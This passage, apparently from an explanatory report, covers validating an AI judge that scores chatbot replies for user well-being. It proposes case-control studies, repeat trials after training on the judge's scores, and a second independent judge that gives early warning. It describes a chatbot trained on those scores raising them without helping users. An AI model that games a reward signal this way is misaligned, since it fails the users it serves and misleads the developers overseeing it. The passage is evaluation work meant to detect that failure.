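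A case-control study is a more practical way to study such harm. Researchers would find people who had been through a crisis, such as a hospital stay for psychosis, and who agreed to share their earlier chats. They would then compare the judge's scores for those chats with its scores for chats from similar users who had no crisis. With 100 cases and 400 controls, they could detect a difference of about 0.3 SD. The comparison would show whether the scores could have been used to identify the risk in time for someone to help. It would not prove that the replies caused harm, because people heading for a crisis also write differently.

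### Testing again after training

A successful trial validates the judge only for chatbots that were not trained on its scores. Training on the scores may raise them without helping users. The registered prediction makes this easy to check. If a four-point difference corresponded to 0.05 SD less loneliness before training, a trained variant that scores four points higher should also leave people about 0.05 SD less lonely. If a new trial of the same size finds no difference, the upper limit of 0.035 SD rules out that effect, and a four-point gain now corresponds to a smaller reduction in loneliness than it did before training.

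Testing several stages of training is better than testing only the final model. The developer could save copies of the chatbot as the judge's score for it rises, say at 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points, and assign people to each. Users' loneliness might fall with each copy until the score reaches 7, then level off or rise. A second judge, with a different rubric and no part in the training, could give an early warning if its scores stopped rising while the first judge's kept going up. Both judges rate only text, so the developer should use the loneliness scores to choose which copy to release.

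Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating well-being evaluations after every major update. A full trial each time would be slow, but a developer could keep a standing panel of consenting users, randomly assign some of them to each new version, and combine the results over a year. The versions tested should include some that the judge scored poorly. Without them, the developer couldn't tell whether users fare worse with the versions the judge rejects.
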